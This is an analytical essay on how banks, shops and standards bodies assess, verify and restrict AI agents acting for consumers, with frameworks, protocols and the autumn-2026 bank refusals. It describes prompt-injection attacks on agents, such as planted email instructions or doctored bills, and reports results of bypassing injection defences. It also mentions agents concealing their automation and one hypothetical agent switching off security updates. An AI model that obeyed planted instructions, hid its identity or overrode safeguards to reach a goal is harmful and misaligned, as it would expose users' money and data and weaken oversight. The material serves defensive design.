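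ARC also gives these agents a 2 for persistence, but explains the score by saying that they can use account history they have kept across sessions, which fits the description of a 3. The 1 for reversibility would mean that every payment could be fully undone.

ARC calls these scores illustrative, warns that added features would easily raise the agent's risk, and lists subjective scoring as a limitation. Still, the example weakens the claim that an agent's powers are facts an assessor can simply look up. The permission to make payments is a fact, but someone has to score it, and under a maximum rule one wrong score can put an agent in the wrong tier.

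### Powers that are dangerous together

Scoring each power separately can also miss the danger of combining them. None of ARC's twelve dimensions measures whether an agent reads material written by strangers, although "system reach" comes close. Reading such material may do little harm if the agent has no secrets to reveal and no way to act, but it is much more dangerous if the agent also has a full inbox and a bank login.

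In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, all at once. For example, a prompt injection in an email could make an agent that manages someone's inbox collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this, because the instructions never reach the agent, there are no private messages to steal, or the agent can't send the messages out.

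Willison prefers this to filters that try to recognise attacks. Vendors may advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, but he calls that a failing grade in security, where an attacker can keep trying.

The trifecta covers only stolen data, and someone who attacks the household agent may want money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Under this rule an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

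- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something, such as a bank balance, or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions.

Meta shows how a developer could apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes untrustworthy inputs. It could run in a test environment with no real data. Or it could read everything but write only to trusted recipients, unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a job. For example, it could research on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens private files.

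In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it also considers whether an agent can change things. He described a study in which 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to defeat 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of them had reported almost no successful attacks. Willison concluded from this that the Rule of Two was the best practical advice available.

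Posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw (2025), he soon objected that the rule overlooks a risk, because an agent that takes untrustworthy inputs and has the power to change things can cause harm even without access to anything private. For instance, it could still follow a planted instruction to post abuse on a public website. Meta itself warns that satisfying the rule isn't enough, because the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, such as paying the same bill twice.

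OpenAI adopted part of this thinking in June 2026, when it released an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts outgoing network requests. Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but the model has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Willison approved of the mode in an entry collected in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* and inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

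Meta's rule is meant to last only until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, and Anthropic has published evidence that this may be getting closer. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests by outside specialists, and Willison (2026) quotes the main result, that none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against three recent models. Willison asked for independent confirmation, and later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

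Even without Rehberger's finding, Anthropic's result would be a weak basis for giving an agent all three properties and access to a bank account, because it covers 72 scenarios for one coding product. A rule about combinations of these properties doesn't need an estimate of how often attacks succeed. But it also doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do, so it can't replace scores for reversibility or the spread of harm.

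Other methods divide an agent's risks differently. According to ARC, the Cloud Security Alliance's Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment has four core dimensions, which should make it quicker to apply than a list of twelve. ARC describes another framework, AURA, as a modular assessment of the risks of autonomy that uses "gamma-based" scoring. Both grade an agent along several dimensions, so they are closer to ARC than to a limit on combinations.

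### A CV ranker that can only read

Suppose an employer gives an agent read-only access to a folder of job applications and asks it to rank them for a recruiter. The agent can't change a file, contact an applicant or reject anyone, but EU law treats this use as high-risk.

The result under ARC is less definite. The agent scores 1 for action authority, and if it also works alone, keeps no memory and has access to a single internal system, it scores 1 on most other factors. Decision scope and blast radius might each score 2, since the ranking affects one department's hiring. The tier then depends on data sensitivity. If the assessor regards applications as confidential, the agent scores 2 on this factor, and its total of 15 points puts it in Tier 2. If the assessor regards them as regulated data because privacy law covers them, the score rises to 3 and the total to 16, which is Tier 3.

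Even when Tier 3 is the right answer, ARC's reason for it is incomplete. Confidentiality matters to applicants, but a perfectly secure agent could still rank a good candidate last because she had taken five years off work. If the employer asked the same agent to sort the applications by date instead, the applicants' data would be just as sensitive and the agent would stay in Tier 3, though hardly anyone would lose a job because of the sorting.

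ARC's decision-scope dimension doesn't solve this problem, because it measures influence on the organisation rather than on the applicant. ARC also has a checklist of extra risk factors that affect the recommended safeguards but not the tier. The checklist includes credit decisions but not hiring decisions.

A defender of grading by powers could reply that influence over a recruiter is itself a power. That seems right, but an assessor can't judge that influence from the agent's permissions alone. With the same read-only access, the agent has little influence if the recruiter reads every application and a great deal if she reads only the top ten. The assessor has to know how the employer will use the ranking, and so has to consider the agent's purpose as well.

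Other frameworks avoid this problem by considering what the agent is used for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. It puts human resources work in the second-highest tier, alongside managing financial accounts, because mistakes in either can be significant but recoverable. IMDA lists the domain and use case first among its factors, and it includes a case study on recruitment software from the company X0PA. People decide whom to shortlist and select, the software shows the reasons for its rankings, and X0PA trains recruiters to watch for mistakes such as misreading an unusual career path. These safeguards address harm to applicants, which tighter permissions on the folder wouldn't prevent.

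### Whether the top tier is too crowded

A single score of 3 puts an agent in the top tier, and ARC anticipates the complaint that this is too restrictive. Its example is software that listens to medical consultations in Britain's National Health Service. The health service introduced the software despite its high-risk features, and ARC says it has greatly improved efficiency. Stricter treatment might have discouraged a useful product.

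ARC replies that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. It argues that tighter governance leads to better innovation in the long run, because developers who learn about a problem early can build safeguards against it, and products that already meet strict standards are more likely to survive when the law becomes stricter.

The reply is a good argument against averaging away a serious risk, but it is less convincing on whether the tiers separate agents well enough to be useful. Of the seven types of agent that ARC scores as examples, four are in Tier 3, three are in Tier 2 and none is in Tier 1. Correcting the transaction agent puts five in Tier 3 and two in Tier 2. Remembering a conversation until the end of the session is enough to keep an agent out of Tier 1. If most useful agents need board approval, boards may start approving them routinely, or employees may avoid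 the process.

The scale also barely accounts for limits on what an agent can do. Its levels for action authority go from changing content straight to full authority to execute transactions. An agent that can pay one electricity company up to $200 a month doesn't fit either description well, and a cautious assessor would give it the same 3 as an agent that can transfer someone's life savings. Adding the cap therefore makes the agent much safer without improving its tier. The scale would work better with a level for payments within fixed limits.

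### The household agent, judged by its powers

On this view, the household agent shouldn't run unattended as its user has set it up. It reads emails and web pages that strangers can write, has access to her inbox and bank login, and can move money, so it has all three properties in Meta's rule. Under ARC, its authority to make payments alone puts it in Tier 3. IMDA advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions. That advice is about an experimental product, and a better-secured commercial agent may deserve more trust, but with the same access it could do much the same things.

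The user's two tasks need different powers, so she could give each to a separate agent. One would search the web for savings rates without access to her inbox or bank. She could tell it roughly how much she has saved and when she might need the money. If a website misled it, she would get a bad recommendation, which she could check before moving any money.

The other agent would read her bills and pay them, but it wouldn't have access to the open web. It could pay only the companies on a list, up to a monthly limit, and her bank would enforce both restrictions. This agent would still read emails from strangers, so a thief could send it a doctored bill. But it couldn't add the thief to the list, much as Meta's email assistant can write only to trusted recipients.

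Her ordinary password wouldn't support this arrangement, because it lets an agent attempt everything she can do herself. A bank that took this view would refuse an agent with her full login and offer it a narrower one. Even then, a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions someone has authorised, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out. If the user had told her agent not to pay a disputed electricity bill and it tried to pay anyway, the bank would let the payment through, because the payee would be on the list and the amount within the limit.

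## The case for verifying whom an agent acts for

The bank could have stopped the payment on the disputed electricity bill if it had known about the customer's instruction. Supporters of a verified mandate want services to receive limits like hers in a form they can check. A bank can't inspect an outside agent's software, and a statement of purpose is easy to fake. *Speed check*, an opinion piece by Lonas, technology chief of the identity-checking company Trulioo, gives the example of an agent that claims to be shopping but only copies a merchant's prices. But the bank can ask who sent the agent and what that person has allowed it to do, and refuse to act until it gets proof. Banks already treat people this way. When someone presents a power of attorney, the clerk checks that the document is genuine and covers the transaction, without judging the person's character.

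Many consumer agents have offered no such proof and log in with the customer's password. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) calls this impersonation rather than delegation, and notes that the logs will point to the customer when an order goes wrong. In October 2026, Meta's Muse agent had no verifiable identity and altered browser details that websites use to detect automation, according to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Meta’s Muse AI Agent Traffic*. Fingerprint sells detection software, but merchants do seem to have trouble detecting agents. Only 23% can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*.

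Hiding the password from the agent doesn't fix this. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* describes how the password manager 1Password hides passwords from Anthropic's Claude, but the website still receives the customer's usual login.

### How a provider signs its agent's requests

The simplest proof identifies the company that runs the agent. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a method known as Web Bot Auth, in which the provider signs the requests that its agent sends to websites:

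1. The provider generates two linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on the web.
2. When the agent prepares a request, the provider's software signs parts of it with the private key. These include the site's name or the page's full address, the time of signing, an expiry time and a label for the key.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature and, usually, a web address where the site can find the public key.
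4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature.

In symbols:

signature = Sign(private key, signed parts of the request)

Check(public key, signed parts, signature) = valid or invalid

A signature check succeeds only if someone signed exactly the parts being checked with the matching private key. An impostor can copy an agent's browser settings but can't produce a valid signature without that key, because the public key only lets people check signatures.

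An impostor could still copy a complete signed request and send it again. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and that agents add a nonce, a random value used for only one request. The nonce prevents reuse only if the site keeps track of nonces and rejects repeats.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the provider's private key recently signed the parts of the request it covers. If it covers only the bank's web address, faulty software on the way to the bank could change the amount of a payment without making the signature invalid.

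The signature doesn't identify the customer either. Meunier and Major forbid providers from tying a signing key to an individual, because websites could use the key to track people. They add that even several signatures on one request don't by themselves express authorisation, delegation or consent. If an agent signs a statement of its intent, the bank learns who made the statement but has no more reason to believe it.

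Web Bot Auth is also unfinished. Meunier, of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, submitted their document as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft expires on 28 December 2026 unless they renew it.

### From the provider's name to the customer's permission

A provider's signature would let a bank tell an OpenAI agent from an impostor, but millions of people may use agents from the same provider. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. They compare this with aviation, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of the same type. A bank could use an agent's identifier to look up both complaints about that agent and known faults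 in the version it runs on. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where a system could have a large impact, and give financial transactions as an example.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) also proposes separate channels for agent traffic, which a service could use to make agents identify themselves. The paper leaves open what an identifier should include and when it should be traceable to the user.

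For a payment, the bank does need to know which user the agent acts for. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions. The person would create a digital authorisation for one agent, and the service would check that the authorisation is genuine. They say this needn't differ much from letting a calendar app read someone's appointments, except that an agent acts more independently, so its permissions need more care.

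A credential of this kind has to record the person, the agent and the permissions. Some other useful contents come from proposals in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, which covers budgets, revocation and rules for passing authority on. Put together, a credential for the household agent might look like this:

| Part of the credential | Contents for the household agent |
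|---|---|
| Principal | The customer, whom the bank has identified |
| Agent | The provider's name and an identifier for this particular agent |
| Permissions | See balances; pay the companies on her list |
| Limits | Up to $200 a month for electricity; this month's disputed bill on hold; no mortgage payments |
| Duration | 30 days, or until she cancels it |
| Passing it on | Another agent may receive some of these permissions but never more |
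| Signature | The bank's, so that it can detect any change to the rest |

The bank can now see that the disputed bill is on hold, so it would refuse the payment.

According to the survey, services have to enforce the credential's limits, and choosing those limits may depend on an AI model. Cryptography can prevent a second agent from getting wider powers than the first, but it can't correct a budget that a model set too high at the start.

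### What is in use in late 2026

Payment companies have moved quickly because someone has to pay for a disputed purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026), which also proposes its own protocol, describes three systems that handle different parts of a transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises the checkout. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the customer's permission as a signed mandate.

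Google's protocol ties the mandate to a hash of the transaction, a short code calculated from the transaction's contents. If a customer approves a pair of shoes for $80 and the order later lists them at $90, the hash no longer matches and the mandate doesn't cover the order. Reusing a valid mandate is a separate danger, and *Provable Authority* cites a proposal by Lan and colleagues to make each mandate work only once.

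Outside payments, the most ambitious scheme is the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", which Meta is developing with the customer-service company Sierra. It began as a plan in October 2026 and reached version 1.0 on 13 November. A participating company publishes a file at a standard address on its website, listing what agents may ask to do there. Agents can browse without an account if the company allows it. When an agent needs an account, the customer signs in on the company's own page and chooses which permissions to grant.

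In the Personal Agent Protocol website's hotel example, any agent could search for rooms, but an agent could see a user's reservations only once she had signed in, and would need her approval to book. After sign-in, the agent uses a short-lived signed token for its requests, and its access lasts until the customer or the company revokes it. Companies can still let an agent sign in with the customer's password, so adopting Poppy doesn't necessarily end password sharing.

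Muse looks for Poppy first on every site it visits, and every shop on the e-commerce platform Shopify publishes the Poppy file automatically. But *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, lists checks of three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, when all four files were still in version 0.4. An agent built only for version 1.0 couldn't have used them, because the two versions are incompatible. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, are planned but not yet available. Poppy can show a shop that a customer let her agent place orders, but it can't yet supply signed proof that she approved a particular order.

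Walmart has built its own version of a mandate. Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta’s Muse shop its shelves* reports that customers can give each agent a separate profile within their account. They can choose to approve each purchase themselves or cap what the agent may spend, for example at $50 or $200. The agent's purchases appear separately from the customer's own, and the customer can turn off its access at any time.

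### Deciding action by action

A service that can verify some agents but not others needn't treat them all the same. Brent Maynard, a security strategist at Akamai, argues that a site should decide what to allow at each page or action, based on what the agent is trying to do and how much the site can verify about it. Akamai sells services that detect and manage bots, so it stands to gain if companies follow this advice, but the argument doesn't depend on its products. A shop loses customers who only wanted to compare shoes if it blocks every agent, and risks fraud at the checkout if it admits them all.

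He also thinks read-only access is too crude as a permanent policy, since many useful actions, such as rescheduling a delivery or redeeming a reward, go beyond reading but don't move money. The table below uses illustrative rules to apply his approach to an online shop.

| Action | Main danger | No proof of identity | Provider's signature only | Signature and customer's permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
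| Browse | Price-copying, heavy traffic | Allow, with a limit on speed | Allow | Allow |
| Log in | Stolen passwords | Send the customer to the shop's sign-in page | Send the customer to the shop's sign-in page | Allow, within the permissions granted |
| Change address | Diverted parcels | Refuse | Refuse | Ask the customer to confirm on her phone |
| Pay | Purchases she didn't want | Refuse | Refuse | Allow up to her limit; ask above it |
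| Refund | False claims, diverted money | Refuse | Refuse | Accept the claim; return money only to the original card |

The provider's signature lets the agent browse faster but does very little else. Every other improvement comes from the customer's permission, because a shop that knows an agent belongs to OpenAI still doesn't know whether the customer wants a new television.

Rules like these would not affect most traffic. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports figures from the security vendor DataDome showing that 8.9% of a sample of Muse's requests reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. Forms made up 81% of these, so logins, carts, payments and new accounts together came to about 1.7% of all requests in the sample. But an agent may load 50 pages and then pay once, so the share of customers who notice the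 stricter rules could be much higher than the share of requests affected.

Actions, like powers, can be more dangerous in combination. Changing a delivery address is normal, and so is placing an expensive order, but a thief would want to change the address and then immediately place the order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. The shop could apply the same idea by asking for confirmation of any large order that closely follows a change of address.

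### A verified agent with the wrong instruction

An agent with a valid signature can still act outside its mandate. A legal update in the National Law Review lists this among banks' worries, with examples such as exceeding a spending limit or changing who receives a payment.

A credential handles both examples if the bank enforces it, but it can't cover an instruction the bank never received. If the customer tells her agent in a chat to wait until her salary arrives before paying the phone bill, and the credential doesn't include that condition, an early payment will look authorized to the bank.

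One reply is to ask for approval of the particular action as well as general permission. The biometrics company iProov has published an experimental specification for this, described in Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*. Before a sensitive action, the service pauses, shows the person exactly what the agent would do, and obtains evidence that a real person approved it. The service checks this evidence before the action goes ahead. This would catch the early phone payment if the customer reads the request. It would also use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save her, so it suits a few serious actions better than every bill.

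Verification has some value even when it doesn't prevent a mistake. The bank can use the record to tell whether a payment was within the customer's mandate, and it can cancel the agent's access without changing her password. If the customer and the agent share a password, neither the bank nor the customer may be able to show whether she or the agent made the payment.

### Agents that stop identifying themselves

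Maynard describes a more awkward problem with OpenAI's Dots, which sign their requests when they work from OpenAI's cloud but not when they use the customer's own computer. OpenAI advises customers to try their connected computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. A shop could therefore turn away a dot that identified itself, only for the same dot to return a minute later looking like the customer.

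This gives a provider a reason to avoid identification whenever it leads to worse treatment. Sites can try to recognise agents that don't identify themselves by how they move the pointer or type, but Fullstory's *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap* argues that such clues soon go out of date because developers keep making agents behave more like people. Maynard similarly argues that when a site favours agents because it recognises their usual behaviour, anyone who imitates that behaviour gets the same favours.

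Defenders of verification can answer that a permission doesn't have to belong to a particular machine. If the agent still used the customer's credential when running on her own computer, the shop could apply the same limits there. But an agent with her password may not need the credential, since it could log in as her and avoid the limits. The shop can remove that advantage only by protecting serious actions in every session, for example by sending a confirmation request to the customer's phone whenever someone changes the delivery address. People who do their own shopping would face the extra step too.

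A shop can also give most providers a reason to identify their agents by offering verified agents quick access to orders and returns, while unverified ones have to click through web pages. A thief has no such reason, so the shop has to keep the confirmation step.

### Privacy, and who gets through the door

The more an agent proves about its user, the more a service can learn about her. Someone comparing mortgage rates may not want 12 lenders to know who she is. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and the people behind them. A permanent identifier that worked everywhere would be especially revealing. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, China has already announced a unified identity system for all AI agents, and Estonia plans to give agents digital identities.

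Much of this exposure is avoidable. A site doesn't need to know the name of an agent's user to let the agent browse, and a bank already knows whose account it is. Other services may need only one fact about the user. Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) describes a system that uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Someone buying wine could prove that she is old enough without handing over her identity record. These are the vendor's claims, and they depend on shops asking only for what they need. A shop that profits from customer data may ask for more.

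Large companies may also gain most from verified access. Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* describes a web divided between sites connected to the agent's provider and sites that the agent enters as if it were the customer. Meta and Walmart can negotiate with each other, but someone who runs a home-made agent has a signing key that no bank recognizes.

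The standards are open, which helps a little. Anyone can publish a key for Web Bot Auth or implement Poppy without paying for a licence, and Shopify generates the files automatically, which saves small shops the work. But Poppy lets each company choose which agents to admit, and a bank could use reliable identification to exclude specifically the agents that look for better savings rates. Verification gives the bank better information but no better reason to act in the customer's interest, so this objection has to be addressed through competition law or regulation rather than cryptography.

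### What the household agent would have to show

A bank that took this view would turn the household agent away if it had only a password. The bank would send the customer to its own sign-in page, where she could issue the credential described above. The agent could then read her balance and pay the listed companies, but it could not pay the disputed electricity bill.

Mercury already offers something close to this. Its customers' agents can check balances and request payments, and Park reports that the company sends a payment only after the request passes the account's approval rules. At the large American banks that refuse outside agents, a customer's agent could only read balances, through a service like Plaid.

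The search for a better savings rate needs less proof because the agent can compare published rates without identifying anyone, as any visitor can. To open an account, it would need a new permission from her that names the bank and the amount.

The list of payees would stop the doctored electricity bill at first. The agent might then ask her to add a new payee and show her a bill with the right logo and roughly the right amount. If she agreed, the money would go to the thief even though the bank had a genuine agent, a valid signature and her recorded consent.

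## The case for restricting agents by default

If the bank had never let the household agent make payments, the thief would have had to persuade the customer to log in and send the money herself. People who favour restriction by default would start every agent with little or no access. Whoever wanted an agent to have more, usually its provider or user, would have to show that it was safe enough.

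They put the burden of proof there because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose the agent has found a better account for the customer's $10,000. If the bank is wrong to stop the agent from making the transfer, she has to make it herself, which might take half an hour. If the bank is wrong to allow it, she could lose the whole $10,000. Letting the agent act is worthwhile only if:

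chance of losing the money × amount at risk < value of the time saved

If she values the half-hour at $20, the chance has to be below $20 ÷ $10,000, or 1 in 500. The agent may well be that safe. The bank can't test the software to find out, but the provider can, so it makes sense to ask the provider for evidence.

By the same calculation, she could let the agent make small payments sooner. Paying a $150 electricity bill might take her five minutes, worth about $3.30 at the same rate, so the agent would be worth using if it lost the money less than once in about 45 payments.

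### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gave organisations similar advice (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises them to consider whether they need an agent at all, since a simpler solution may carry less risk. For household bills, that might be the bank's automatic payments, which can't follow an instruction hidden in an email.

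The agencies are cautious mainly because they think it can be nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. This is because an agent may behave differently during a test, and the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions. Small changes in wording can also alter a test's result, and tests only partly reproduce real conditions.

They sort the risks into five categories. The right-hand column below applies each one to the household agent.

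| Risk | How it arises | The agencies' example | The household agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs | A procurement agent has broad access to money, email and contracts | It has her full login but only needs to pay a few companies |
| Design and configuration | Someone sets up the surrounding system badly | A support agent relies on an old permission that the system should check every time | The bank checks permissions at login but not at each payment |
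| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unexpected way | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts | Told to avoid late fees, it pays every bill at once and overdraws her account |
| Structural | Agents and tools pass mistakes to one another | One agent makes something up and others accept it as true | It relies on a false savings rate from another company's agent |
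| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and the logs don't show which one made the error | She can't tell whether the agent or a thief sent a payment |

In the procurement example, an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To make the work go smoothly, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on this one. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and because the requests come from a trusted agent, they don't set off an alarm and they look normal in the logs.

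Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own powers on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. The procurement agent had a harmless purpose and a genuine identity, so checking either wouldn't have stopped the attack. Narrower access would have limited the damage, and the organisation could have started there and widened access only as the agent proved reliable.

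The agencies recommend that an organisation increase an agent's access and independence in stages, keep evaluating it, and take access away after failures. When the agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Until tests and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For the household agent, this could mean delaying every transfer by two days so that the customer has time to cancel. At 4% interest, the delay would cost her about $2.20 on a $10,000 transfer.

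The guidance offers little evidence about how large the risks are. Its main scenarios are hypothetical, and it doesn't estimate how often such failures happen. It tells organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but doesn't define the upper limit of "low-risk". It also doesn't describe a test that an agent could pass to get more access, so an organisation could follow the advice indefinitely without deciding that an agent qualified.

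### Agents that nobody should build

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and object to the development of some agents, whatever access other people might later give them. The authors, who were then at the AI company Hugging Face, rank AI systems by how much control people have given up:

1. The model produces an output that doesn't affect what the program does next.
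2. The model chooses between paths that people have written.
3. The model chooses a tool and how to use it.
4. The model decides which steps to take and when to stop, using functions that people have provided.
5. The model writes and runs new code.

Under one definition, a system is fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. The step up to this level of autonomy, the last of five, is especially important for security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent may write code that gets around the block in a way they didn't foresee.

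To compare the benefits and risks, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They grouped these under 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and considered how increasing autonomy would affect each one. They concluded that people face more risk as they give up more control, and found no clear benefit in full autonomy. In one of their examples, an agent connected to a bank account so that it can shop for its user could also empty the account.

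Some researchers disagree. They argue that fully autonomous systems could help us understand human intelligence or make up for human errors, and that a system as capable as a person might help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a system that capable. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another.

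This argument rests on reading and reasoning, with no measurement of how quickly risk grows. The paper also identifies benefits that can grow with autonomy, such as assistance and efficiency. Its conclusion still holds if an agent can deliver most of those benefits without full autonomy, and the household agent probably can. To pay an electricity bill, it needs to choose its own steps, but it doesn't need to run code outside its limits. The argument therefore supports firm limits on the household agent, but it doesn't show that a bank should refuse the agent.

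### The refusals of autumn 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse*, 2026). Within six weeks, several large companies had refused to let agents like it act for their customers.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it refused | What it still allowed or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September (first report) | Amazon | Muse on its shopping site | Shopping in person or with Amazon's own AI tools |
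| 13 October | JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents acting in customers' accounts | Reading data such as balances through services like Plaid |
| 14 October | Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents logging in for clients | Planned connections for balances and research, but not for moving money |
| 16 October | Citigroup | Outside agents logging in or making transactions | Limited read-only access through certain providers |

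Before blocking Muse, Amazon asked Meta to keep it off its site, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't sought permission, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

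Meta had already described its safeguards in *Introducing Muse* (2026). Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, and it asks the user before making a purchase. A separate agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. These measures address the danger of a leaked password, if they work as described, but not Amazon's complaint that it couldn't tell when Muse was visiting.

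The banks were more worried about agents moving money. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told analysts, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them" (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). JPMorgan gave no date for allowing agents direct access.

Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only, so Schwab would have to set permissions that prevent agents from moving money.

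Published counts of the banks blocking agents differ. The National Law Review refers to four hard blocks in its text, but its table shows three, at JPMorgan, Schwab and Citi. Wells Fargo changed its terms to put the risk on customers instead of blocking agents outright. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* also names four institutions, with Bank of America as the fourth. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for their payments.

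Morgan Stanley was also blocking agents by 22 October, although a spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen any rogue agents on its platforms. Blocking agents before anything has gone wrong makes sense if the burden of proof is on the agent, but such a block is not evidence of how dangerous agents are.

The other evidence from the banks is thin. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was stopping 10 to 20 attempts a week by agents to move client money, which is very few for a company that holds $13.3 trillion in client assets. But Schwab can count only the agents it detects. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot agents that use customers' passwords, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. The National Law Review, however, describes such agents as indistinguishable from the customer. If that is closer to the truth,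 Schwab's count could be far too low.

The lack of confirmed customer losses is reassuring, but it isn't strong evidence that agents are safe, because the banks were already stopping some of them.

The banks have another reason to refuse shared passwords, even when an agent behaves well. Customers who get used to giving their passwords to software are easier targets for thieves with fake agents. The National Law Review reports that criminals are already using fake agents in phishing campaigns against retail and payment systems.

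### The cost to customers

A block inconveniences the customer far more than the agent's provider. The customer has chosen, and perhaps paid for, a tool that now can't do the job. Among those PYMNTS classes as "AI power users", 37% already rely on AI more than any other tool to manage their money. Power users aren't typical customers, but a block affects them first.

Some companies go beyond blocking agents. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This could deter people who use agents to grab scarce tables, but it would also punish someone who only wanted help booking dinner.

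Supporters of restriction can reply that the customer keeps most of the benefit, because an agent can still find the better savings account and she can make the transfer herself. That's a good answer if she is comfortable with online banking, but a poor one if she has failing eyesight and uses an agent because the bank's website is too hard to read. The bank could make an exception in that case by letting her authorise an agent to pay a few named companies, much as it might accept a relative with a power of attorney.

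### What read-only access covers

Read-only access is the usual compromise. It lets an agent check balances, look for unusual spending and help with a budget, but the agent can't use that connection to send money, even if something goes wrong. Customers already give similar permissions to budgeting apps such as Quicken.

But, as Maynard objected, many useful jobs require more than reading. An agent with read-only access can't book a hotel or update an address, and it can't prevent some kinds of harm. If it notices a suspicious card payment at 3 a.m., it can send an alert but can't freeze the card, and the customer may be asleep.

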